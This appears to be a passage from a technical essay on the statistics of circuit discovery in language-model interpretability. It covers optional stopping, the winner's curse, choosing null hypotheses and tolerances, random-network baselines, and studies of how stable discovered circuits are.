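| Procedure | False edges reported | Real edges reported | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test on the first batch of prompts | 48 | 32 | 60% |
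| One test on all ten batches together | 48 | 40 | 55% |
| A test after every batch, stopping at the first pass | about 185 | 40 | 82% |

Using ten times as much data improves the result slightly if the researcher tests once at the end. If the researcher instead tests after every batch, up to the same maximum amount of data, and stops at the first success, more than four in five reported edges are false. Researchers want to stop early because it saves a lot of computation, since strong edges need only one batch. Procedures that control the false discovery rate correct for the number of edges tested, as a later section explains, but they need valid p-values or e-values, and a p-value from a search that stopped at its first success is not valid.

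### Selected edges look stronger than they are

An edge passes the test partly because of its true effect and partly because of luck in the sample of prompts. The luck tends to be favourable among the edges that pass, so their measured effects are too large on average. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. The figures below again assume 100 prompt pairs, a standard deviation of 0.2, a tolerance of 0.02 and a single test per edge.

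| True effect | Chance of passing | Average measured effect if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% | 0.061 |
| 0.03 | 13% | 0.063 |
| 0.05 | 44% | 0.068 |
| 0.10 | 99% | 0.101 |

The edge with a true effect of 0.02 appears three times as strong as it is, while the estimate for the strongest edge is almost exactly right. The first three edges are also hard to tell apart once they have passed. Their true effects differ by a factor of 2.5, but their average measured effects all lie between 0.06 and 0.07, because an edge is reported only if its measured effect is at least 0.053.

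Ranking edges and keeping the top k also exaggerates the effects of the edges kept, even without an explicit test. If none of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges had any effect, and the sampling errors were independent with a standard error of 0.02, the largest measured effect would typically be around 0.08. Stopping early makes the exaggeration worse because it fixes the estimate when the running average is high.

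Nobody seems to have measured the winner's curse for circuit edges, but it has been measured in medicine. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 randomised trials by van Zwet and colleagues, which estimated that effects are exaggerated on average for the p-values most often reported as significant. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 90% of the time. A circuit search can correct this more easily than a trial can. Once the edges are fixed, measuring them again on prompts not used in the search gives unbiased estimates of their effects.

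### The view that stopping rules are irrelevant

All these rates describe what would happen if someone repeated the search many times. Many Bayesian statisticians think that is the wrong question to ask about the data in hand. They appeal to the *likelihood principle*, which holds that all the evidence data provide about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood, the probability of those data for each possible value of the quantity.

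Suppose patching an edge changes the model's answer on 6 prompts out of 100. If the true rate is p, the likelihood is proportional to p^6(1 − p)^94, whether the researcher planned to use 100 prompts or to stop at the sixth change. The plan affects only a constant factor, which cancels when we compare different values of p. Frequentist estimates do depend on the plan. In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the record of a 1959 meeting, the statistician M. S. Bartlett pointed out that for these same numbers the unbiased estimate is 6/100 if the researcher planned to use 100 prompts, but 5/99 if the plan was to stop at the sixth change.

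*Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (Edwards, Lindman and Savage, 1963) drew the practical conclusion that it is "entirely appropriate to collect data until a point has been proven or ...". Letting the stopping plan affect the p-value can look absurd. In a joke Mayo retells, an analyst tells a researcher that 169 observations give a p-value of 0.048. Using the same data, the analyst then withdraws the p-value because the experimenter had meant to continue until the result was significant, and later reinstates it because the plan had been 169 observations all along.

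Mayo argues that a researcher who tries again after each failure has carried out a different procedure, one that is more likely to find an effect where there is none. She considers this a fact about the experiment, not about the researcher's private intentions. Mayo has defended this position for decades, and returned to it in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025).

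At the 1959 meeting, Peter Armitage asked L. J. Savage whether a researcher could sample until the Bayesian probability of the null value was as small as they liked, just as they can sample until a test reaches any desired significance level. Savage answered that this is impossible and gave an example. An urn holds either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. Someone who wants to "prove" the first possibility draws balls, putting each one back, until the evidence favours it by more than 10 to 1, which takes three more reds than blacks. If the urn holds three black balls, the probability of reaching that point is only 1/27, even with unlimited draws.

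A similar protection holds for averages, provided the Bayesian has put some prior probability on the null value itself. The *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the null hypothesis. de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, use a textbook case in which the observations have a standard deviation of 1, the null hypothesis is a mean of zero, and the alternative draws the mean from a standard normal distribution. In terms of Z_n, with δ = 0, the Bayes factor is

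B_n = exp( n·Z_n² / (2(n + 1)) ) / √(n + 1).

A Z_n of 1.96, just significant at the two-sided 5% level, gives a Bayes factor of 0.67 with 100 observations. With 10,000 it gives 0.07, which favours the null hypothesis by about 15 to 1. To reach a Bayes factor of 20, Z_n has to be 3.3 with 100 observations and 3.9 with 10,000. The required value grows roughly with the square root of log n, faster than the curve in the law of the iterated logarithm, so the researcher can no longer count on reaching it. The probability of ever reaching a Bayes factor of 20 under this null hypothesis is at most 5%.

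Much depends on the prior, however. With a flat prior, which spreads belief evenly over all possible means, the Bayesian 95% interval is the same as the ordinary one, and a researcher can keep sampling until it excludes zero. Mayo quotes Berger and Wolpert, defenders of the likelihood principle, who accepted this but held that the researcher misleads the Bayesian only from a frequentist point of view.

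De Heide and Grünwald used simulations to test a more common choice, a standard Bayesian test with a default prior. They stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. When they drew the true effects from the prior, the stated odds were accurate, even with optional stopping. They then fixed the true effect at 0.3 standard deviations, a plausible value. The stated odds were only slightly off with a fixed sample size, but clearly too high with optional stopping. A Bayesian who really believes the prior need not worry about this, but few people believe a default prior in that sense. De Heide and Grünwald note that if their prior is applied to the height of maize in metres, it implies a more than one in twenty chance that a new fertiliser adds six metres.

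A Bayes factor's protection against false positives holds automatically only when the null hypothesis completely specifies the distribution of the data, as in the textbook case. The hypothesis "this edge's average effect is at most 0.02" does not specify a single distribution, since countless distributions of effects over prompts satisfy it. Ramdas and Wang point out that a Bayes factor for such a hypothesis keeps its guarantee if the true distribution is drawn from the researcher's prior, but usually not otherwise. Switching from p-values to Bayes factors would therefore not by itself give a circuit search a reliable error rate.

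The two sides disagree less about the arithmetic than about its relevance. Savage did not dispute that repeated testing at the 5% level eventually rejects a true null hypothesis, and took this as a reason to abandon such tests. The philosopher of science Andrew Backe accepts that the stopping rule does not affect a Bayesian analysis of the data, but argues that it still matters for judging how reliable an experiment is, and that some stopping rules should be unacceptable to both sides. Backe's view seems right for automated circuit search, because a stated error rate is a claim about how often the procedure goes wrong, and the stopping rule is part of the procedure.

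### When the inflation is negligible

Stopping early does little harm when an edge's true effect is far from the tolerance and the first look already uses many prompts. Strong edges pass at the first look, so the stopping rule never affects their result. In GPT-2 small, for example, some edges have an average effect over 100 pairs that is about 20 standard errors above zero.

Edges with no effect are also unlikely to pass by mistake if the first look uses enough pairs, because their true effect is below the tolerance. Suppose all 32,491 edges had a true effect of zero, with the tolerance at 0.02 and the standard deviation at 0.2 as before. About 130 of them would pass a first look at 100 pairs. With a first look at 1,000 pairs, an average of 0.025 would pass, or one edge in every forty searches. Later looks would add almost nothing, because the standard error shrinks as pairs are added while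 the gap between zero and the tolerance stays at 0.02.

That leaves the edges whose effects lie within two or three standard errors of the tolerance. Nobody seems to have counted them for a real circuit, and the number will depend on the task, the tolerance and the number of prompts. It could be large in a network where thousands of edges each contribute a little. Reporting an edge with a true effect of 0.019 when the tolerance is 0.02 is a minor mistake in itself. But if the search found that edge with 100 prompt pairs, the published effect will probably be around 0.06, and a reader will mistake it for an important edge.

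## What should a circuit claim be tested against?

To interpret a 5% error rate, we need to know which null hypothesis the researcher tested. The calculations so far have used the null hypothesis that an edge's average effect is no larger than δ. A circuit can pass a test against one null hypothesis and fail against another.

| Null hypothesis | Rejecting it supports the claim that | Main weakness |
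|---|---|---|
| The edge has no effect (μ_e = 0) | the edge has some effect, however small | It is false for nearly every edge |
| The edge's effect is at most δ | the effect is large enough to matter | Someone has to choose δ |
| The edge's effect is no larger than that of most random edges | the edge stands out from the rest | Some edges stand out in any network |
| The circuit is no more faithful than most random circuits | the circuit is better than a random selection | A circuit with many useless edges can pass |
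| The finding is no stronger than in a network with randomised weights | the finding depends on what the network learned | This is a low bar |

### Why zero is a poor choice

Suppose an edge has a true effect of 0.002, less than a thousandth of GPT-2 small's logit difference on the indirect-object task, and the effect varies between prompt pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2. A one-sided 5% test of "no effect" detects this edge 6% of the time with 100 pairs, 26% of the time with 10,000 and 94% of the time with 100,000. If the network had 10,000 such edges, the search would report about 600, 2,600 or 9,400 of them. None would be a false discovery, because each edge has an effect, but the length of the list would depend mostly on how many prompt pairs the researcher used.

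With a tolerance of 0.02, adding prompts instead makes the same edge less likely to pass. It passes about 0.5% of the time with 100 pairs and practically never with 10,000.

### Choosing a tolerance

A tolerance of 0.02 is about 0.6% of a logit difference of 3.5. Whether that is the right size depends on what the circuit is for, so it can't be determined statistically. Small effects can also add up. If patching effects were additive, 175 edges with an effect of 0.02 would account for the whole logit difference, although none of them exceeds the tolerance. A researcher who drops such edges therefore still has to check that the circuit suffices without them. The researcher should also fix the tolerance before seeing any effects, because otherwise the results could influence the choice of tolerance and therefore which edges pass.

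Failing the test does not show that an edge is unimportant. To claim that, the researcher has to test the opposite null hypothesis, that μ_e is at least δ. Suppose 100 pairs give an average effect of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02. The researcher can reject neither hypothesis, so the edge remains undecided.

A one-sided tolerance also counts every edge that pushes against the right answer as unimportant. Conmy and colleagues found a similar problem with ACDC. When it used the logit difference, it missed the heads in the indirect-object circuit that lower the right name's score, and with the KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds. A researcher who wants to include such edges can test whether the absolute value of μ_e exceeds δ.

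Even then, an average can hide effects that cancel. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples from a related method, which swaps internal values that should be interchangeable if an explanation is right, then checks whether average performance changes. In one example, a model adds up a list whose last number is either 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. A false explanation is that the last number doesn't affect the model's answer. Swapping that number at random gives an error of 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter and 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation passes the test.

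A commenter on that post suggests averaging the absolute change on each input, so that opposite effects don't cancel. An edge that raises the logit difference by 0.3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.3 on the others would then have an effect of 0.3, although its μ_e is zero. Commenters disagreed about whether this is an improvement. One argued that someone who wants to explain good average performance need not explain interference that helps as often as it hurts. Another replied that effects which cancel on these prompts may not cancel on others, which matters for predicting how the model will generalise. Both positions are reasonable, but they define different null hypotheses. Using absolute effects also makes a null hypothesis of zero even less useful, because a change in the score on a single prompt refutes it.

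### Three tests for an ideal circuit

Shi and colleagues designed five tests for circuits that have already been found, and applied them to six circuits. Two were the indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small. The induction circuit, from a two-layer model, continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text. The docstring circuit, from a four-layer model, predicts the next argument name in Python documentation. The last two came from small models that a compiler had built from short programs, so their correct circuits were already known.

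Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit in the null hypothesis, so a circuit passes if the test does *not* reject.

The *equivalence* test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each prompt. An ideal circuit should do better than the model about as often as it does worse. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε.

Shi and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so the circuit should outscore the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit slightly worse than the model on every prompt would fail, while one far better on half the prompts and far worse on the rest would pass. An exact copy of the model would also fail, because it never outscores the model. The compiled circuits match their models exactly, and Shi and colleagues counted them as passing without applying the test.

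The *independence* test removes the circuit and scores the rest of the model on each prompt. If the circuit alone performs the task, these scores should carry no information about the full model's scores on the same prompts, so the null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores are independent. Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between them, then repeatedly shuffled one set and counted how often the shuffled scores showed a stronger dependence than the real ones. This null hypothesis has the same weakness as a null hypothesis of exactly zero effect, because with enough prompts even a trivial dependence leads to rejection.

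The *minimality* test looks for unnecessary edges. It measures the average absolute change in score when one edge leaves the circuit, but it needs something to compare that change with. Shi and colleagues' solution was to create *inflated circuits*:

1. Add a random path from input to output, with at least one edge that is not already in the circuit.
2. Choose one of the new edges at random, remove it and record the change in score.
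3. Repeat this 10,000 times for each GPT-2 circuit, or 1,000 times for the others, to get a reference distribution.
4. Compare each edge of the original circuit with that distribution.

The null hypothesis is that the edge has a larger effect than over 90% of the random edges. Rejecting it marks the edge as unnecessary, and a circuit with even one unnecessary edge fails the test.

| Circuit | Equivalence: how often it beats the model | Independence: p-value | Minimality |
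|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass (identical by design) | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.67) | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail (7%) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |

A tick in the paper's main table must mean a pass, because the compiled models have ticks for independence with p-values of 1. The caption describes a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, which would reverse the results. The docstring circuit passes the minimality test in the main text, but the appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as passing and reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stood out from the random ones.

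The null hypothesis describes a good circuit, so a flawed circuit can pass because the test had too little data to find the flaw. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often this happens in the equivalence and independence tests. A lack of data may have helped the induction circuit, whose data came from only 40 text sequences.

### How many edges were unnecessary?

Shi and colleagues also removed edges from the finished circuits one at a time, starting with those whose removal changed the score least. The Greater-Than circuit could lose about 50% of its edges and remain just as faithful. The indirect-object circuit could lose about 20%, although its faithfulness fluctuated along the way, probably because some of its heads lower the model's preference for the right answer.

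These edges may not be false discoveries in the sense of μ_e ≤ δ, because Shi and colleagues measured effects inside the circuit, not in the full model. The researchers who traced the circuits also did not claim any error rate. But the result affects comparisons with hand-traced circuits. The 68 edges ACDC found were about a quarter of the 262 in the Greater-Than circuit. If half of the 262 are unnecessary, ACDC missed fewer necessary edges than that fraction suggests. Conmy and colleagues warned that the hand-traced circuits probably contained unnecessary edges and lacked some important ones.

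Shi and colleagues suggest that their test, which compares edges with random ones, could replace the hand-picked threshold τ in ACDC. That would work less well for searching an entire network, because a tenth of all edges are above the 90th percentile by definition. In GPT-2 small that is about 3,250 edges, whether or not any of them matters. The comparison also fails if the random edges do almost nothing, as happened with the docstring circuit. Then even a tiny effect stands out, and the test becomes much like a test against zero.

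Testing many edges requires a correction for the number of tests. Shi and colleagues used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of edges tested to keep the family-wise error rate at or below the chosen level. Conmy and colleagues' version of the indirect-object circuit has 1,041 edges, so the p-value threshold for each test would fall from 0.05 to about 0.00005. The correction makes little difference when each edge is compared with 10,000 random edges. An edge then counts as unnecessary if it beats fewer than about 88.8% of them, compared with 89.5% without the correction.

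The correction matters so little because it covers only the random variation from drawing edges, which the researcher can reduce by drawing more. The minimality test keeps the prompts fixed, so its 5% error rate does not cover the risk that another sample of prompts would make different edges look unnecessary. The two tests that compare whole circuits have the same limitation.

### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

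Shi and colleagues designed two tests that are easier to pass, because real circuits are rarely ideal. In both, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is nothing special, so rejecting the null supports the circuit claim.

The *sufficiency* test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than over 90% of random circuits. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by joining random paths through the model until the circuit reached a chosen size. They drew 100 for each comparison, so a circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass at the 5% level. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits outperformed random circuits containing 30%.

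The indirect-object circuit contains only about 3% of GPT-2 small's edges, so its result shows that the researchers found something real. But a random circuit with 90% of the edges lacks about a tenth of the important ones, which may be enough to stop it from working. The test also cannot detect useless edges. The Greater-Than circuit passed even though half of its edges could be removed.

The *partial-necessity* test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when the random circuits could include any of the model's edges.

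In this test, replacing every value in the model with its corrupted version surprisingly did less damage on the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks than replacing only the circuit's values. This is probably because a fully corrupted model answers the corrupted prompt, whereas a partly corrupted one has to combine information from two prompts. The pattern disappeared when Shi and colleagues set the removed values to zero instead. They concluded that a circuit's quality cannot be judged only by the damage from removing it.

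### If the same prompts chose the circuit

All five tests treat the circuit as fixed before the test begins. Shi and colleagues warn that researchers could misuse the tests by p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. Even researchers who don't intend to misuse the tests can get unreliable results if they test a circuit on the same prompts they used to select it.

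Suppose no edge in GPT-2 small has any effect, and a search keeps the 100 edges with the largest average measured effects on 100 prompt pairs. Each of these edges therefore has a larger measured effect on those prompts than 99.7% of the network's edges. If the researcher compares them with random edges on the same prompts, all 100 clear the 90% threshold, and the circuit looks minimal. On new prompts, the 100 edges are no different from the others, and about 89 of them fail the test.

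The sufficiency test has a similar problem. A search may examine thousands of circuits and keep the best, while each random circuit used for comparison is drawn only once. Some of the selected circuit's advantage on the prompts used in the search is therefore luck.

This could affect one of Shi and colleagues' results. The induction circuit, which did best among the circuits from trained models, came from an ACDC search, and Shi and colleagues took their 40 test sequences from the study that ran the search. If the search used some of the same sequences, the induction circuit had an advantage over the hand-traced ones. Testing on new prompts would remove that advantage. Alternatively, running the entire search on a network that has nothing to find would give the comparison the same advantage.

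### Searching a network that has learned nothing

Conmy and colleagues tried this with what they called *reset networks*. They shuffled parts of the attention weights in each layer of the two-layer model that performs induction, which destroyed the learned behaviour but preserved general properties such as the average size of the internal values. They then searched the reset network for a circuit whose predictions matched those of the original network, so a successful search would have found a circuit for a behaviour the reset network does not have.

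Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two other methods. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, and Head Importance Score for Pruning ranks components by a gradient-based score and keeps the highest. All three matched the original predictions much better when they searched the trained network. But both alternatives also made progress on the reset network when they replaced removed values with zeros, and Subnetwork Probing did so to some extent with corrupted values. They took this as a sign that these methods are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist. The evidence comes from comparing curves for one task on one small model, without a formal test or an error rate.

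Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turn the idea into a general test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown.

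Méloux and colleagues ran their own version of the dead salmon experiment on BERT, an older language model. They gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the vectors for each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05. A simple classifier trained on the averages also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

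The correlations may be false positives from multiple testing, as with the salmon, since about one in twenty unrelated directions will pass an uncorrected 5% test. The classifier probably succeeds because even a random network turns different words into different vectors, which lets the classifier learn different labels for "wonderful" and "terrible". Correcting for multiple tests would not remove this result, because the null hypothesis that the vectors contain no information about sentiment is false. But the result does not show that the network *learned* anything about sentiment.

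Méloux and colleagues therefore propose applying the same method to B networks with random weights and computing

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

They tried this with classifiers trained on the internal values of real models, and used 20 random networks for each comparison. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. In a different model, the final layers predicted the locations of places significantly better than their randomised counterparts.

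With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network does equally well, the p-value rises to 0.095. Twenty networks are therefore too few to correct for multiple tests. A Bonferroni correction for all 1,041 edges of the indirect-object circuit would require more than 20,000 networks.

Méloux and colleagues suggest faithfulness as a possible score for a circuit, but they did not test any circuits. Faithfulness to a random network is hard to interpret. If the random network gives "Mary" and "John" nearly the same probability on both clean and corrupted prompts, the usual formula divides by a number close to zero. With the KL divergence, almost any circuit might match such a network well. Conmy and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the reset network's circuits with the original network's predictions.

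This test has an advantage for searches with a flexible stopping rule. If the researcher applies the whole procedure to every random network, including the repeated looks and abandoned attempts, the random networks have the same chances as the trained one of producing an impressive circuit by luck. But rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that the trained network differs from random ones, not which of the circuit's edges matter, and Méloux and colleagues themselves call avoiding dead salmons "a very low bar".

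### When several circuits are equally good

All of these tests assume the claim is either true or false. The harder problem is that a behaviour may have more than one correct circuit.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly when run alone. They then looked for ways to explain every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent explanations per circuit. When they trained networks of different sizes, the median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

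Some of the 85 circuits may just be larger versions of others, but choosing the smallest did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, which gives some reason to hope that networks trained on more tasks have fewer alternatives. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can run the same exhaustive check on a large language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not appear there in the same form.

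This makes a false discovery harder to define. Wang and colleagues give an example of two parallel circuits, which we can call A and B. Suppose a search reports A.

| Claim about circuit A | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| Circuit A suffices for the behaviour | Yes |
| Each edge in A has an effect above δ in the full model | No, because B takes over |
| Circuit A is *the* circuit for the behaviour | No, because B is another |

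A 5% error rate for the first claim does not limit the error rate for the other two. Testing more prompts would not resolve the disagreement, because it would remain even if the researcher knew every effect exactly. Researchers have to define a false claim before a statistical procedure can limit how often they make one. The next section describes other reasons that circuits can vary when a search is repeated.

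A pragmatic reply is that an explanation does not have to be unique to be useful. If A predicts what the model will do and how to change it, it may not matter that B would too. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. On this view, researchers should state what they want to use the circuit for and test whether it serves that use, for example by checking whether it predicts the effects of new interventions.

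The reply works as long as the alternatives agree wherever the researcher plans to use them. Two circuits that match on every tested prompt can still behave differently on other kinds of prompts, and someone who relies on a circuit to show a model is safe would care about that difference. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* similarly argues that an explanation is only as reassuring as the most harmful mechanism consistent with it.

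The tolerance null hypothesis avoids part of this problem. Once the researcher has fixed the model, the population of prompts, the corruption method and the output measure, μ_e is a single number that is either above δ or not. In the dead-salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues likewise distinguish the effect of patching a component, which has a unique value, from the claim that the mechanism is located in that component, which does not follow from the effect. A search can therefore have a meaningful error rate for edges even if many circuits in the network would do equally well.

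## How well do discovered circuits hold up when the search is repeated?

Researchers can't directly count the false discoveries in a published circuit, because nobody knows the true average effect of every edge in a real language model. They can instead repeat the search and check whether it finds the same circuit. They usually measure overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges that appear in both circuits divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 have an overlap of 72/128, or about 0.56.

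### New samples of prompts

In their study of circuit search as statistical estimation, Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 *bootstrap* datasets. They built each one by randomly drawing prompts from the original dataset, with replacement, until it was the same size, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. They searched GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B using attribution patching with integrated gradients. The tasks included indirect objects, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in which the model must choose the verb form that matches a singular or plural noun.

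The table gives the mean overlap between pairs of circuits. The figure in brackets is how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| Greater-Than | not listed | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

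The average overlap was 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one combination in the table reaches it.

Some of these circuits were poor matches for the full model. If a circuit disagrees with the model on two thirds of the prompts, we can learn little from its instability about circuits that work. Some were probably also very small. When Méloux and colleagues compared search settings on the Instruct model, its indirect-object circuits had between 3 and 12 edges. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of only 0.75.

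The average overlap of 0.56 may also exaggerate how much a circuit would change with fresh prompts. When Méloux and colleagues drew new datasets for the same tasks, the average rose to 0.79. This gap is surprising because bootstrap samples should vary about as much as fresh samples of the same size. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, the circuit's disagreement with the full model also fell from 66% to 15%, which suggests that the two experiments differed in more than how they sampled prompts.

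Attribution patching adds noise. The exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small had standard deviations of about half the mean, but estimates from basic attribution patching often had standard deviations larger than the mean. Doubling the standard deviation relative to the mean quadruples the number of prompts needed for the same relative precision.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduce this instability with a different score. Both their method, CEAP, and the integrated-gradients method move the input from corrupted to clean in K steps and record the value a and the gradient g at each step. Integrated gradients multiply the total change in a by the average gradient:

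(a_K − a_0) · (g_0 + … + g_{K−1}) / K.

CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in a during that step:

g_0(a_1 − a_0) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1}).

Suppose *a* rises from 0 to 0.9 while the gradient is 1, then from 0.9 to 1 while the gradient is 0. CEAP gives a score of 0.9, which matches the actual change in output. Integrated gradients gives 0.5 because it weights both steps equally.

Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits across four models and three tasks. The circuits found with CEAP overlapped either more than those found with integrated gradients or about as much.

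Other results vary widely. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its search with three random seeds and different sets of prompts, and found overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0. *CircuitSteer* (2026) compared two samples on the model Gemma-2-2B and found overlaps of 0.58 for sycophancy and 0.77 for another behaviour. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) makes routine repetition easier with a check that repeats the search on three samples and reports the mean overlap, although three samples give only a rough estimate.

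### New wording

Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

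Méloux and colleagues found a higher average overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, but they compared circuits found from whole datasets, and averaging over many prompts can hide differences between individual prompts.

Two correct searches can disagree if they use different prompt templates. If an edge has an effect of 0.10 on half the templates and none on the rest, its average effect μ_e is 0.05, so a search over all of them with a tolerance of 0.02 should include it. A search that uses only the templates where the edge has no effect will correctly leave it out. The two searches test different null hypotheses because their prompts come from different populations.

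Faithfulness also varies between prompts, but Wu and colleagues consider this largely harmless. For one prompt, a 31-edge circuit scored 0.27 away from the ideal value of 1, and a larger circuit scored about 80 away. Such extreme values usually occur when the full model's output barely changes between the clean and corrupted prompts, because the formula for faithfulness divides by that change.

### New search settings

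In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices at once, including the output measure, the sample of prompts and the *ablation* method, which determines what replaces the value of a cut edge (a corrupted value, an average or zero, for example). Mahale registered the analysis plan in advance and took every option from published software. The study tested only GPT-2 small on identifying indirect objects. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

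Mahale wanted to know whether two auditors would describe the model the same way in documents required by the EU's AI Act. Mahale used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how many components it uses. The statements differed for 73% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the next most common attributed it to the late layers.

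Much of this disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same sizes. The searches therefore found more than noise, but these averages combine very different cases:

| Edges in circuit | Statements differ, discovered circuits | Statements differ, random circuits |
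|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Just over half of the equal-size comparisons are between ten-edge circuits, so these pairs largely determine the 27% disagreement rate. Another 40% are between circuits with 5,000 or more edges, and these pairs never disagree. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits were described more consistently than discovered ones, but only because a large random circuit touches nearly every component and so always gets the same description. We don't yet know whether these percentages are typical, but Mahale has planned a replication on a second model.

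No single setting explained most of the disagreement. Fixing the output measure lowered the overall rate from 73% to 59%, and fixing the ablation method lowered it to 70%. Fixing the sample of prompts made almost no difference, because all the other settings still varied. Circuit size depended mostly on the combination of ablation method and type of corrupted prompt, which accounted for 79% of the variance in log size.

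Méloux and colleagues also found that the discovered circuit depends heavily on the search settings. On the Instruct model, one attribution method found a nine-edge indirect-object circuit that shared only one edge with the six-edge circuit they used for comparison. For Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, they varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. About half of those 464 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and only a handful appeared in more than 80%.

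In another experiment, researchers corrupted prompts with random noise of different strengths, and the discovered circuits changed with the strength. Since μ_e depends on the corruption, all of these circuits could be correct, but a researcher who reports results for only one noise strength should limit the claim to that strength.

### Do different edges do the same job?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits with different edges work differently. In its copying task, the model sees five random words, a target word and ten unrelated words. The first five words then appear again, and the model has to predict the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture. ACDC produced 75 circuits, from five Pythia models and three independent datasets for each of these five conditions.

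Circuits from the same band had a mean overlap of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. The mean overlap between circuits from different bands was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower. A researcher who ran one search per band on the largest model would have seen very different circuits, and might have concluded that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms. But repeated searches within a single band produce circuits that differ nearly as much.

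The circuits performed similarly despite having different edges. On another dataset from the same band, they averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of their accuracy on their own dataset, depending on the model. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits improved performance on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

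The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to use two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pairing, and confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The tests then found differences in both the edges and the performance of the circuits.

Each band's own edges had a small advantage when cut edges carried corrupted values (p ≤ 0.028 in every model), but this advantage was not significant in any model when cut edges carried average values (p ≥ 0.093). Evaluating whole components instead of individual edges made a larger difference. When every component in the circuit kept all its outgoing connections, the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions rose from 12–62% to 51–99%. Evaluating whole components can therefore make an incomplete set of edges look faithful.

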